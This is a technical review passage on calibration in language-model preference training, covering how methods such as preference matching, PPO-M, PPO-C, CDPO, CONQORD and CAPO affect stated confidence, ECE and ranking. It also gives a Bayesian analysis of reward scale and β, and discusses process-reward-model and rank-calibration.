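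Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predictions were more evenly spread. They think differences in length may explain this, since each extra token lowers a response's likelihood. This makes the measurement weaker evidence that a model has lost an opinion, because a model may give one long wording of a view a tiny probability and still express the view often in other words.

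### Preference matching as a remedy

To remove the bias, Xiao, Li and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the regulariser −log π(y|x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

The best policy then gives each response y a probability of exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses, with no reference model in the formula. With two answers, rewards of 0.69 and −0.69 give weights of 2 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The paper proves that, if the policy can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, only this regulariser has this property, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

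Dropping the reference model can make the text unreadable, because almost all possible token sequences are meaningless and the reward model gives each of them some weight. This happened in a test with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, where perplexity, the inverse of the typical token probability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. The practical version therefore applies the new regulariser only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

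The match was measured by the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's forecasts over pairs of responses. With β = 1, the conditional method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. For OPT, the best reported figures were 0.68 with the method and 1.16 without it. At β = 0.1, the improvement for Llama-2-7B was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. At β = 1, the method also raised the text's perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64 and its average length from 108 to 254. The policy was matched to the reward model, so these figures measure a match with human preferences only if the reward model is itself preference-calibrated.

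Xiao, Li and colleagues want matching only for prompts whose answer depends on opinion or taste. For example, a model asked to suggest a drink can usefully offer coffee and tea in the proportions people prefer them. On a factual question where 80% of annotators choose the right answer, a matched policy would give the wrong answer 20% of the time, while the "collapsed" policy would be right 92% of the time.

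## Calibrated rewards that do target stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues adjust the reward, as Cal-DPO does, but they do it to calibrate the model's stated confidence. Answers that the model marks "Confidence: 8" should be right about 80% of the time. Whether the method achieves this kind of calibration depends on which statements of confidence the adjusted reward favours.

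### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models cause overconfidence by giving higher scores to answers that sound sure. To test this, they added a confidence line to the responses in RewardBench's labelled pairs, with a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and explained the scale in the prompt. In some comparisons, the two responses were identical except for the confidence number, which was high in one and low in the other. In others, the chosen response had the low number and the rejected response had the high one.

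When the text was identical, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the text was originally chosen or rejected. When the chosen response had the low number, the models picked the rejected response much more often than on the original pairs. The effect appeared in both ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and the implicit rewards of a model trained with DPO. Its strength varied across the other reward models in the study, and it was weaker without the instruction about the scale.

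Users want high confidence after a good answer, so the evidence of bias comes from the rejected responses. But a rejected response is less preferred, not necessarily wrong. The test also can't show that training on such a reward makes a model more confident, because showing that requires a training run.

### PPO-M: pairs that differ only in stated confidence

PPO-M, short for PPO with calibrated reward modeling, corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. Each preference pair becomes four responses, because the chosen and the rejected text each appear once with a high number and once with a low one. The reward model R then trains on

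L = −log σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) )

The loss rewards high confidence after a chosen response and low confidence after a rejected one. It never compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so it relies on what the reward model has already learned about quality. Adding the ordinary preference loss did not improve calibration.

The team took about 2,500 pairs from each of a dozen datasets. Where a dataset had scores, they kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. In one mathematics dataset, a small difference often meant that both solutions reached the same answer, so teaching the reward model to penalise confidence in one of them would have been a mistake.

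Even with perfect labels, this loss doesn't favour calibrated statements of confidence. Suppose the reward model can't tell apart a group of responses, of which 70% are chosen and 30% rejected. Its average loss is lowest when σ(reward for high − reward for low) = 0.7, so the reward for high confidence exceeds the reward for low by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy that maximises reward will then state high confidence every time, as it would whenever the share chosen is above 50%. The loss also treats 7 and 10 alike, since both count as high. In practice the effect on the model was mild. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model trained with ordinary PPO tended to write 10 and the PPO-M model tended to write 9.

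### PPO-C: a bonus for stated confidence

PPO-C, or PPO with calibrated reward calculation, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence line from a response, scores what remains, and then computes

r = r̂ + w · ( r̂ − Δ ) · ( s − 0.5 )

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence line, and Δ is a running average of such scores that gives each new batch a weight of 10%. The stated confidence s is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is 2. For an answer that scores 1.0 above the running average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 2 × 1.0 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 to the reward, and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8.

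| Score relative to the average | Bonus at s = 0 | Bonus at s = 0.1 | Bonus at s = 0.5 | Bonus at s = 0.9 | Bonus at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| +0.1 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The bonus is linear in s, so it is always largest at 0 or 1. For any answer above the average, even barely, it is largest at a confidence of 1. The same holds when the outcome is uncertain. If answers of some kind score 1 above the average 70% of the time and 1 below it 30% of the time, the expected difference is 0.4 and the expected bonus is 0.8(s − 0.5), which is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.4 at a confidence of 1.

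In this example the bonus equals 1 − 2|s − z|, where z is 1 for answers above the average and 0 for those below it, so PPO-C trains on absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Even if every answer above the average were correct and every answer below it wrong, the model would gain by stating more extreme confidence than it has.

The formula doesn't include correctness. The score r̂ reflects what people prefer, so a popular misconception can earn a bonus for certainty. Comparing r̂ with an average over many prompts is also a problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss determines only the difference between rewards for the same prompt. Two reward models could fit the same preference data equally well even if one scored every response to a medical question one point higher than the other did. With the higher-scoring reward model, PPO-C would push confidence up on medical questions, regardless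 of how accurately the language model answers them.

A policy that fully maximised this reward would therefore state a confidence of only 0 or 10, and it would be calibrated only if every answer it rated 10 were right and every answer it rated 0 were wrong. Calibration at intermediate confidence levels can improve only if the policy stops short of that maximum, which the KL penalty helps ensure.

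### ECE, AUROC and accuracy after PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets. The table shows Llama's results on two of them, with the model answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. In the control run, as in PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the original reward model scored the responses, including the confidence line.

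| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% | 0.461 | 0.551 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 0.544 | 46.5% |
| Control run | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 0.548 | 0.525 | 44.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 0.581 | 47.0% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 0.349 | 0.486 | 44.6% |

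The control run is the best evidence that biased reward models matter. When the original reward model scored the stated confidence, calibration was worse than after ordinary PPO, and on CommonsenseQA the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The paper also claims that ordinary PPO harms calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning. For Llama, however, PPO lowered the ECE in nine of 12 tests (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning). A lower ECE doesn't mean that the model became less confident. On school-level mathematics with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. A model that claimed certainty every time would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which was 0.452 before PPO and 0.261 after. The model was evidently close to claiming certainty every time both before and after PPO, and its ECE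 fell because it was right more often.

PPO-M and PPO-C lowered ECE on both datasets in the table with little loss of accuracy. The paper's statement that they also consistently raised AUROC is too strong. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-M's AUROC was lower than ordinary PPO's and PPO-C's was almost the same. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C's 0.486 is slightly worse than chance. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 makes the pattern clearer. TruthfulQA ECE fell from 0.443 to 0.349, but AUROC fell too, from 0.555 to 0.486. The model's confidence came closer to its accuracy on average while carrying less information about which answers were right, as one would expect if the bonus mainly pulled down a level of confidence that was too high. (On questions from professional exams, AUROC rose a little with w, from 0.503 to 0.526.)

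Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team fixed Δ at its starting value instead of updating it, the ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, worse than after ordinary PPO. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning raises scores, so most answers soon exceed a fixed average and the bonus favours certainty for nearly all of them.

PPO-M and PPO-C largely preserved Llama's general ability. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades multi-turn conversations, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C eliminated the calibration benefit, with an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA.

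### CDPO: the same pairs in DPO

A model trained with DPO is its own reward model, so the PPO-M comparisons can go directly into the DPO loss. Leng and colleagues' calibrated DPO (CDPO) adds the two confidence comparisons, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary comparison of chosen and rejected responses.

The log-likelihood of a response y followed by a confidence c is log π(y|x) + log π(c|x, y). Two copies of the same response share the first part, which cancels when the loss subtracts one implicit reward from the other. What remains is

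β log[ π(high|x, y) / π_ref(high|x, y) ] − β log[ π(low|x, y) / π_ref(low|x, y) ]

The added terms therefore train only the number the model writes after its answer. Their optimum is as extreme as PPO-M's. If 70% of similar responses are chosen, this difference should be 0.85. The experiments use β = 0.01, so the log-ratios themselves must differ by 85. A model at that optimum would practically never state low confidence for such responses. Training presumably left the model far from this optimum, because it made only one pass over the data at a small learning rate.

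The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B already trained with DPO. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, it had an ECE of 0.291 and an accuracy of 61.8%. Further DPO on the new data, without the confidence comparisons, gave an ECE of 0.212 and an accuracy of 64.9%. CDPO gave 0.104 and 66.1%, so part of its improvement over the starting model came from the extra data alone.

CDPO often improved discrimination too. On school mathematics with written reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718. This rise is better evidence than a fall in ECE that the stated confidence carried information about correctness, even though the labels record preferences rather than correctness. The training data included two sets of mathematics pairs, where the preferred solution is usually correct.

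The paper describes the fall in ECE as consistent across all six datasets, but on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, CDPO raised the direct-answer ECE from 0.085 to 0.097. Further DPO alone gave an ECE of 0.015 but a worse AUROC, 0.522 compared with 0.724 for CDPO. The paper also reports ECE cuts of more than 50% on three datasets, but the cut on professional exams was about 40%.

### CONQORD: confidence tied to quality scores

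Tao, Yao and colleagues had already tried something close to PPO-M in *When to Trust LLMs* (2024). They trained a reward model to prefer good responses with a confidence of 0.9 and bad ones with 0.1 over the opposite combinations. Reinforcement learning with this reward lowered ECE but also lowered accuracy, because poor answers with low confidence counted as well aligned and were easy to produce. PPO-M largely avoided the loss of accuracy, perhaps because it adjusted a reward model that had already learned to score quality.

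Their solution, CONQORD, keeps a separate quality score R_Q and adds a bonus for putting confidence in the same order as quality. For response i in a group of responses, with stated confidence c_i, the bonus is

R_A(i) = Σ ( c_i − c_j ) · ( R_Q(i) − R_Q(j) ), summed over all other responses j

Suppose two responses have quality scores of 2 and 1. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give each response a bonus of 0.1, and so do confidences of 0.2 and 0.1. The bonus doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so it can't match that level to accuracy. Confidences of 1 and 0 give the largest possible bonus, 1.

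For a group of n responses, the part of the sum that depends on c_i is n · c_i · (R_Q(i) − the group's average score). As in PPO-C, this is linear in c_i, with a slope that depends on the response's score relative to an average. The quality score R_Q(i) comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, and correctness plays no direct part.

On TruthfulQA, CONQORD cut ECE from 0.633 to 0.186 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.338 to 0.023 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.589 to 0.494 for Llama-2-13B. The small drop for Llama-2-13B is unsurprising because the objective doesn't fix the level of confidence. Despite its low ECE, Mistral-7B discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers, with a correlation of only 0.15 between confidence and correctness. Accuracy held steady for three of the four models but fell from 42.1% to 37.0% for Zephyr-7B.

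### Direct Confidence Alignment: stated confidence tied to computed confidence

A model's stated confidence may also disagree with its token probabilities. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) used DPO to bring stated confidence closer to token probability on multiple-choice questions. The rejected response in each pair is the model's answer with its stated confidence. The chosen response is the same, except that it gives the probability the model assigned to its answer letter as the confidence. If a model picks B with probability 0.62 but states 95% confidence, the chosen response gives 62%.

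This doesn't consider whether B is right, as Zhang and colleagues say. Their "calibration error" is the stated confidence minus the computed one, so a model could get every question wrong and have a calibration error of zero. They argue that consistent reporting makes a model more transparent, and they acknowledge that the method is most useful when the token probabilities are better calibrated than the stated confidence.

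The results depended on the model. For Gemma-2-9B, the average gap between stated and computed confidence fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Most of its confidences were already above 90%, so the training may have reinforced an existing tendency toward high confidence. The gap grew from 23.0 to 48.9 points for Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 32.8% to 21.0% for Mistral and rose from 29.7% to 37.8% for Llama, though the method does not target accuracy.

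*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) bases its preference labels on correctness. Its method, CURE, also builds DPO pairs that share the same claims and differ in confidence, but it corrects the confidence after checking each claim against retrieved evidence. On a test of written biographies, this stage cut ECE from 0.438 to 0.195 and raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.688. ECE was still higher than the base model's 0.124, because earlier training stages had made calibration much worse.

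### CAPO: likelihood ranking tied to correctness

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), a method developed for mathematics that also uses correctness as the label. CAPO modifies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to one question. GRPO weights each answer's update by its reward minus the group's average. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight answers are correct, every correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and every wrong one −0.25, regardless of the probability the model gave it.

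Wang and colleagues measure confidence by perplexity, so an answer counts as confident if its tokens had high probability on average. During GRPO training, accuracy rose, but this confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They prove that GRPO's gradient matches that of the pairwise loss −t, where t is the correct answer's average log-probability per token minus the wrong answer's. This loss depends only on the sum of t across pairs. It is therefore lower for two pairs with t values of 0.7 and −0.3, where one pair is in the wrong order, than for two correctly ordered pairs with values of 0.1 and 0.1.

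CAPO instead uses the loss log(1 + exp(−t/τ)), which levels off as the correct answer's lead grows. With τ = 0.5, the total loss is 1.20 for leads of 0.1 and 0.1 and 1.26 for leads of 0.7 and −0.3, so it is lower when both pairs are ranked correctly. In this report's terms, this is sequence-likelihood calibration with a length correction, where quality means correctness. CAPO also ignores correct answers that are very unlikely under the original model, because they are probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers that are very likely under it, because they are probably near misses.

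On the 2025 AIME competition problems, the area under the curve was 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO. Accuracy after CAPO was similar to GRPO's or better. Unlike the AUROC defined earlier, this measure only compares answers to the same question. It is the average over questions of how often a correct answer outranks a wrong one. Suppose the right and wrong answers to a hard question have perplexities of 1.6 and 1.8, and those to an easy question have 1.1 and 1.2. Both questions get a perfect score, but by perplexity the model is more confident in the wrong answer to the easy question than in the right answer to the hard one.

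The paper separately tests confidence across questions by letting the model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. CAPO gave higher precision than GRPO at the same coverage. The paper does not report ECE, partly because perplexity isn't a probability of being correct.

### Three questions for any paper on calibration

You can't tell from a method's name which kind of calibration it offers. Cal-DPO, from Xiao and colleagues, stands for Calibrated Direct Preference Optimization, and CDPO stands for Calibrated DPO. But *C2-DPO* (2025) uses CDPO for conservative DPO, the label-smoothing method, which *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) abbreviate as cDPO.

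Three questions are more reliable:

- What does the method compare with what? Confidence calibration needs a confidence on one side and correctness on the other.
- Do the comparisons stay within one prompt or run across prompts? Ranking the responses to one prompt doesn't determine how often a given level of confidence is right over many questions.
- Which metric does the paper report? ECE measures the match between confidence and accuracy, AUROC measures order, and win rates measure neither.

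The questions also help with papers that use confidence terms in passing. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) present CW-PO, which trains a small model on some of the human labels and uses it to label the remaining pairs. CW-PO weights each pair in the DPO loss by 2(p − 0.5), where p is the small model's predicted probability that the preferred response wins, so a p of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.6. They call this weight "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but that doesn't establish that responses given an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time.

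| Method | What training compares | Within one prompt or across prompts | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-DPO | Each implicit reward with a fixed target | One response at a time, with the same targets for every prompt | Win rates and benchmark accuracy |
| CDPO (calibrated) | High and low stated confidence after the same response, with preference labels | Within one prompt | ECE, AUROC and accuracy across questions |
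| Conservative DPO | The predicted chance that the chosen response wins with 1 − ε | Within one prompt, with the same ε for all | Performance when some preference labels are wrong |
| CAPO | The likelihoods of correct and wrong answers | Within one question | AUC within each question, and accuracy |
| CW-PO | Two responses, weighted by a small model's forecast of the preference | Within one prompt, with weights that vary across prompts | How often a reward model prefers the new model's response to the SFT model's |

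Of the five, only CDPO was tested for confidence calibration. It lowered ECE in experiments, but its training labels are preferences, so the improvement may not carry over to data where people prefer wrong answers. CAPO trains on correctness, but its results cover only how it ranks answers, and its perplexities would need a separate adjustment to become probabilities of being right.

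## Whether one kind of calibration implies another

A model can rank the answers to every question perfectly and still be far too unsure or too sure of them. The scale of a reward affects confidence, but it leads to calibrated confidence only under narrow conditions. Simple invented cases are enough to establish both points. Figures below without a named source are calculated from such cases, not measured.

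### Ranking and confidence

A model can rank answers perfectly and still have poorly calibrated confidence. Suppose each question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49. It always ranks the right answer first, but it is right 100% of the time at a confidence of 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49.

Adding a margin doesn't solve the problem. A hinge loss with margin m reaches zero once the better answer is e^m times as probable as the worse one. Between the two answers, the better one then has a probability of 0.73 for m = 1 and 0.99995 for m = 10. If the model keeps that ratio on new questions but ranks the right answer first only 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.07 with the first margin and 0.20 with the second. A margin of ln 4, about 1.39, would give a confidence of 0.8 and an ECE of zero, but on easier questions,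 where the model is right 95% of the time, the margin would have to be 2.94. Zhao and colleagues chose their margins empirically, not to match a rate of correct answers.

Good confidence calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. If every question asks for the result of a fair coin toss, a model that gives heads and tails 0.5 each has an ECE of zero but doesn't rank either answer above the other. Wang and colleagues make the same point about a model that assigns 0.5 to both right and wrong answers. This is why they train CAPO towards "relative calibration", where correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than "absolute calibration", where confidence equals the chance of being right.

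On two-answer questions, a model can have both perfect ranking and perfect calibration only if it gives the right answer a probability of 1 on every question. For example, a model with a calibrated confidence of 0.7 must rank the wrong answer first on 30% of the questions where it has that confidence.

Ranking losses can conflict with calibration because they compare responses to the same prompt, whereas calibration pools answers to different prompts. Sharpening the model's distribution doesn't change the order of the answers to a prompt, even if the degree of sharpening differs between prompts. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling them gives 0.69 and 0.31, and taking the tenth power gives 0.983 and 0.017. The first answer ranks higher in all three cases, but only one of its three confidences can match the model's accuracy on a given group of questions.

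### How a reward gap changes confidence

Reward scale is different because it fixes the size of the lead. The odds formula from the discussion of preference collapse, written in terms of rewards instead of vote shares, is

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] × exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

Training multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. The table shows the result for a gap of 1, the gap between Cal-DPO's conventional rewards of +1/2 and −1/2.

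| Reference model's probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99997 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.999995 |

At β = 0.1 the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the reference model's probabilities hardly matter any more. A reward of 1 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 10 with β = 1, so whether a reward scale is right for confidence depends on β. As the two-answer case showed, this also holds for a preference-calibrated reward.

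Whether a confidence of 0.92 or 0.99997 is too high depends on how often A is right, which the formula doesn't include. Judging the policy's confidence requires considering how much a preference label should change one's belief about whether A is right.

### Preference training as Bayesian updating

In Bayesian reasoning, a person revises a prior probability using evidence to get a posterior probability. For two answers, A and B, the posterior odds of A over B are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is right divided by its probability if B is right.

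Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for the best policy as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They note that keeping a full distribution over responses lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty.

Their posterior, however, describes the text a model should produce, given a reward. It describes beliefs about which answer is correct only if exp(r/β) equals the likelihood ratio for correctness.

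Suppose the reference model is calibrated, so answers it gives a probability of 0.6, like A, are right 60% of the time. One annotator judges each question and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Out of 100 such questions, A is right on 60, and the annotator chooses A on 48 of those. B is right on the other 40, and the annotator wrongly chooses A on 8 of those. The annotator therefore chooses A 56 times and is right 48 times, or 85.7%. The odds calculation gives the same result, 1.5 × (0.8/0.2) = 6 to 1.

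With a reward gap of 1, the policy reaches odds of 6 to 1 only if exp(1/β) = 4, so β must be 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. The same β also gives the correct odds when the annotator chooses B, which is correct on 32 of those 44 questions (72.7%).

| β | Confidence when the annotator chose A (right 85.7% of the time) | Confidence when the annotator chose B (right 72.7% of the time) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
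| 2 | 0.712 | 0.524 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.644 | 0.07 |
| 0.72 | 0.857 | 0.727 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.831 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.99993 | 0.20 |

The policy is underconfident at the top of the table and overconfident at the bottom. Xie and colleagues argue that DPO produces overconfidence because its loss depends on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, not on the policy's absolute probabilities. They are right about the loss, but this shows only that it doesn't target calibration. The policy becomes overconfident when β is also too small given how reliable the labels are.

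If annotators are right with probability a, the β that matches their accuracy at a reward gap of 1 is 1 / ln(a/(1 − a)). This gives a β of 1.88 for annotators who are right 63% of the time, 0.46 for 90% and 0.22 for 99%. A β of 0.1 would match annotators who make one mistake in about 22,000 judgements.

Two annotators who are independently right 80% of the time would agree with each other on 68% of two-answer questions. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time in two well-known RLHF projects, and with researchers 77% and 63% of the time. An accuracy of 80% is therefore a plausible guess, though those annotators were judging quality, often where there was no correct answer.

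Cal-DPO's fixed rewards are the same for careful and careless annotators, though Xiao and colleagues' definition of scale calibration allows other values. A developer who knew that annotators were right 80% of the time could set the reward gap to β ln 4, with rewards of about +0.07 and −0.07 at β = 0.1, and the best policy would then have the correct posterior. But preference data don't provide an estimate of annotator accuracy. Korbak and colleagues themselves say that the Bayesian perspective offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

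### Where the Bayesian reading breaks down

Actual training may never reach the best policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that Korbak and colleagues' result describes a limit and only suggests what happens in practice. Developers often stop training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. At β = 0.1 the best policy adds 10 to the log-odds of A, while the annotator's vote justifies adding 1.39, so a run that happened to stop about a seventh of the way to the best policy would be calibrated.

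A more basic difficulty is that the calculation above applies only to questions the annotator has judged, and users ask others. Suppose the model can't tell the 100 questions apart. The annotator chose A on 56 of them, so a reward fitted to the votes has a gap of ln(56/44), or 0.24. On a new question of the same kind, A is still right 60% of the time, so the reference model's confidence of 0.6 is still calibrated. The best policy instead gives A 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 0.1, because the votes reflect the same 60% that the reference model's confidence already reflects, and the formula counts it twice.

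Preference data can teach a model to tell questions apart, and its confidence should then change. How much depends on how well the model now separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither β nor the reward gap measures. Better labels don't change this. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is almost never wrong, so near-certainty is justified on the problems it has checked, but not on a new problem that the model may get wrong.

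Annotators may also share the reference model's mistakes, since both have absorbed the same popular misconceptions. Suppose annotators are still right 80% of the time overall, but choose A on 57 of the 60 questions where A is right and on 17 of the 40 where A is wrong. A vote for A is then right 57 times out of 74, or 77%, and a vote for B is right 23 times out of 26, or 88%. The matching β is 1.24 for A votes and 0.41 for B votes, so no single β is correct for both. If annotators always chose the answer the reference model gives the higher probability, their votes would carry no information and A's probability should stay at 0.6.

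More votes make the mismatch worse. If 100 annotators were independent and each right 80% of the time, a split of 80 to 20 would multiply the odds by 4^60, or about 10^36. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward gap is ln 4, which at β = 1 multiplies the odds by only 4, the same as one annotator's vote. The reward gap reflects how opinion divides, not the weight of evidence. If the same 100 people all relied on one misleading source, even a factor of 4 could be too much.

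Finally, the reference model may not be calibrated. Suppose that it gives A a probability of 0.9 when A is right 60% of the time. After the independent annotator chooses A, the correct posterior is still 0.857, so the vote should lower the model's confidence in A from 0.9. No positive β can lower it when the reward favours A. This is a realistic starting point for developers who begin a new round of preference training from a model that has already been through one. Five released models had average ECEs ranging from 0.111 to 0.256 across Xie and colleagues' seven tasks.

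### Rewards that are probabilities of being correct

The reward and confidence senses of calibration coincide when the reward estimates the probability of correctness. Verifiers, which judge whether an answer is right, and process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can both produce such rewards. If a verifier's score of 0.8 is meant as a probability, it has the right absolute size exactly when 80% of the answers that receive it are correct.

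Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested process reward models in this way. They stopped solutions to mathematics problems after each step and had the language model that wrote them finish each one many times. They took the share of attempts that reached the correct answer as the true success probability and compared it with the reward model's score. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open model, was overconfident. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on the competition problems in MATH500, depending on which language model wrote the solutions, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder AIME problems.

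Overconfidence of this kind can lead a developer to generate too few solutions, though it doesn't matter for choosing the best of them, because only their order counts, as Park and colleagues point out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a developer needs about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts to have a chance C of at least one success. For a 99% chance, that is 44 attempts when p is 0.1 but only 7 when p is 0.5. If a reward model's estimate is 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, the developer would stop after 7 attempts, with a 52% chance of success.

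In Park and colleagues' experiments, the uncalibrated scores led to about one attempt per question. On MATH500, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 22.8% of questions right with these scores, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With calibrated scores, it got 46.2% right using 64% as many attempts as when it always made 64.

They calibrated the scores by retraining the reward model's last layer to predict quantiles of the success probability, such as a value low enough that the true probability should exceed it 90% of the time. On the AIME problems, ECE fell to between 0.004 and 0.098. The lowest ECE was for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which solves about 0.4% of these problems on a single attempt, so a reward model that always predicted failure would have about the same ECE.

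*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses optimal transport, a method for mapping one distribution onto another, to predict every quantile at once. For solutions that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote to the AIME problems, this method lowered ECE from 0.77 to 0.42, still very poor. Park and colleagues had measured 0.51 before calibration for the same reward model and generator. The two papers' Brier scores differ just as widely, so the choice of bins can't be the only reason for the gap between 0.77 and 0.51. Ma and colleagues say that their method can't fix a reward model that ranks solutions unreliably, and that it is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

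This work calibrates the verifier but doesn't change the policy. Using calibrated scores as rewards would not by itself calibrate the policy. Suppose a verifier correctly gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the reference model again gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gap is 0.6, so the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.998 at β = 0.1. Using the logarithm of each score as the reward, with β = 1, gives 0.857. This is correct if the verifier started from even odds and used evidence the reference model lacked. If the verifier's 0.8 already accounted for all the evidence, 0.857 is too high. In that case, the preference-matching regulariser, which removes the reference model from the formula, would give exactly 0.8 with the same rewards.

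The verifier can also become miscalibrated during training. Park and colleagues observe that a partial solution's chance of success depends on which model continues it, but a process reward model's input doesn't include this information. As the policy improves, it will complete more partial solutions correctly, so scores that were accurate at the start will become too low. Training can also push the policy towards answers that the verifier overrates, which makes the scores too high.

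### Rank-calibration: order across questions

Rank calibration falls between ranking the answers to one question and matching confidence to accuracy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a measure of confidence rank-calibrated if answers with higher confidence are more often correct, on average, across a set of questions. This requires comparisons across prompts, as confidence calibration does, but like a ranking it depends only on the order of the values. It therefore also applies to measures such as sequence likelihood that were never meant as probabilities of being correct.

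Rank-calibration error (RCE) compares each group's position by confidence with its position by accuracy. Suppose that four equal groups of answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 40%, 55%, 50% and 70%. The middle two groups are in the wrong order. Each is one position off out of a possible three, so the RCE is the average of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, or 0.17. Swapping the two middle accuracies reduces the RCE to zero but leaves the expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.21.

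Huang and colleagues prove that, when answers are either right or wrong, a confidence measure is rank-calibrated exactly when some strictly increasing rescaling would make it calibrated. So calibration implies rank-calibration, but not the reverse. They also prove that the calibration error and the rank-calibration error can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 1/2.

If answers are right 65% of the time and the confidence assigned to them varies at random between 0.64 and 0.66, the ECE is about 0.005 but the RCE is 1/2, the value for a completely uninformative measure. If the confidence is exactly 0.65 for every answer, the RCE is zero because no two answers are ranked in the wrong order, so a low RCE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful.

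The likelihood of an answer can be nearly rank-calibrated on one dataset but not on another. For Llama-2-chat, Huang and colleagues measured a rank-calibration error (RCE) between 0.014 and 0.049 on TriviaQA, depending on the sampling settings and the measure of correctness, and between 0.097 and 0.212 on Natural Questions.

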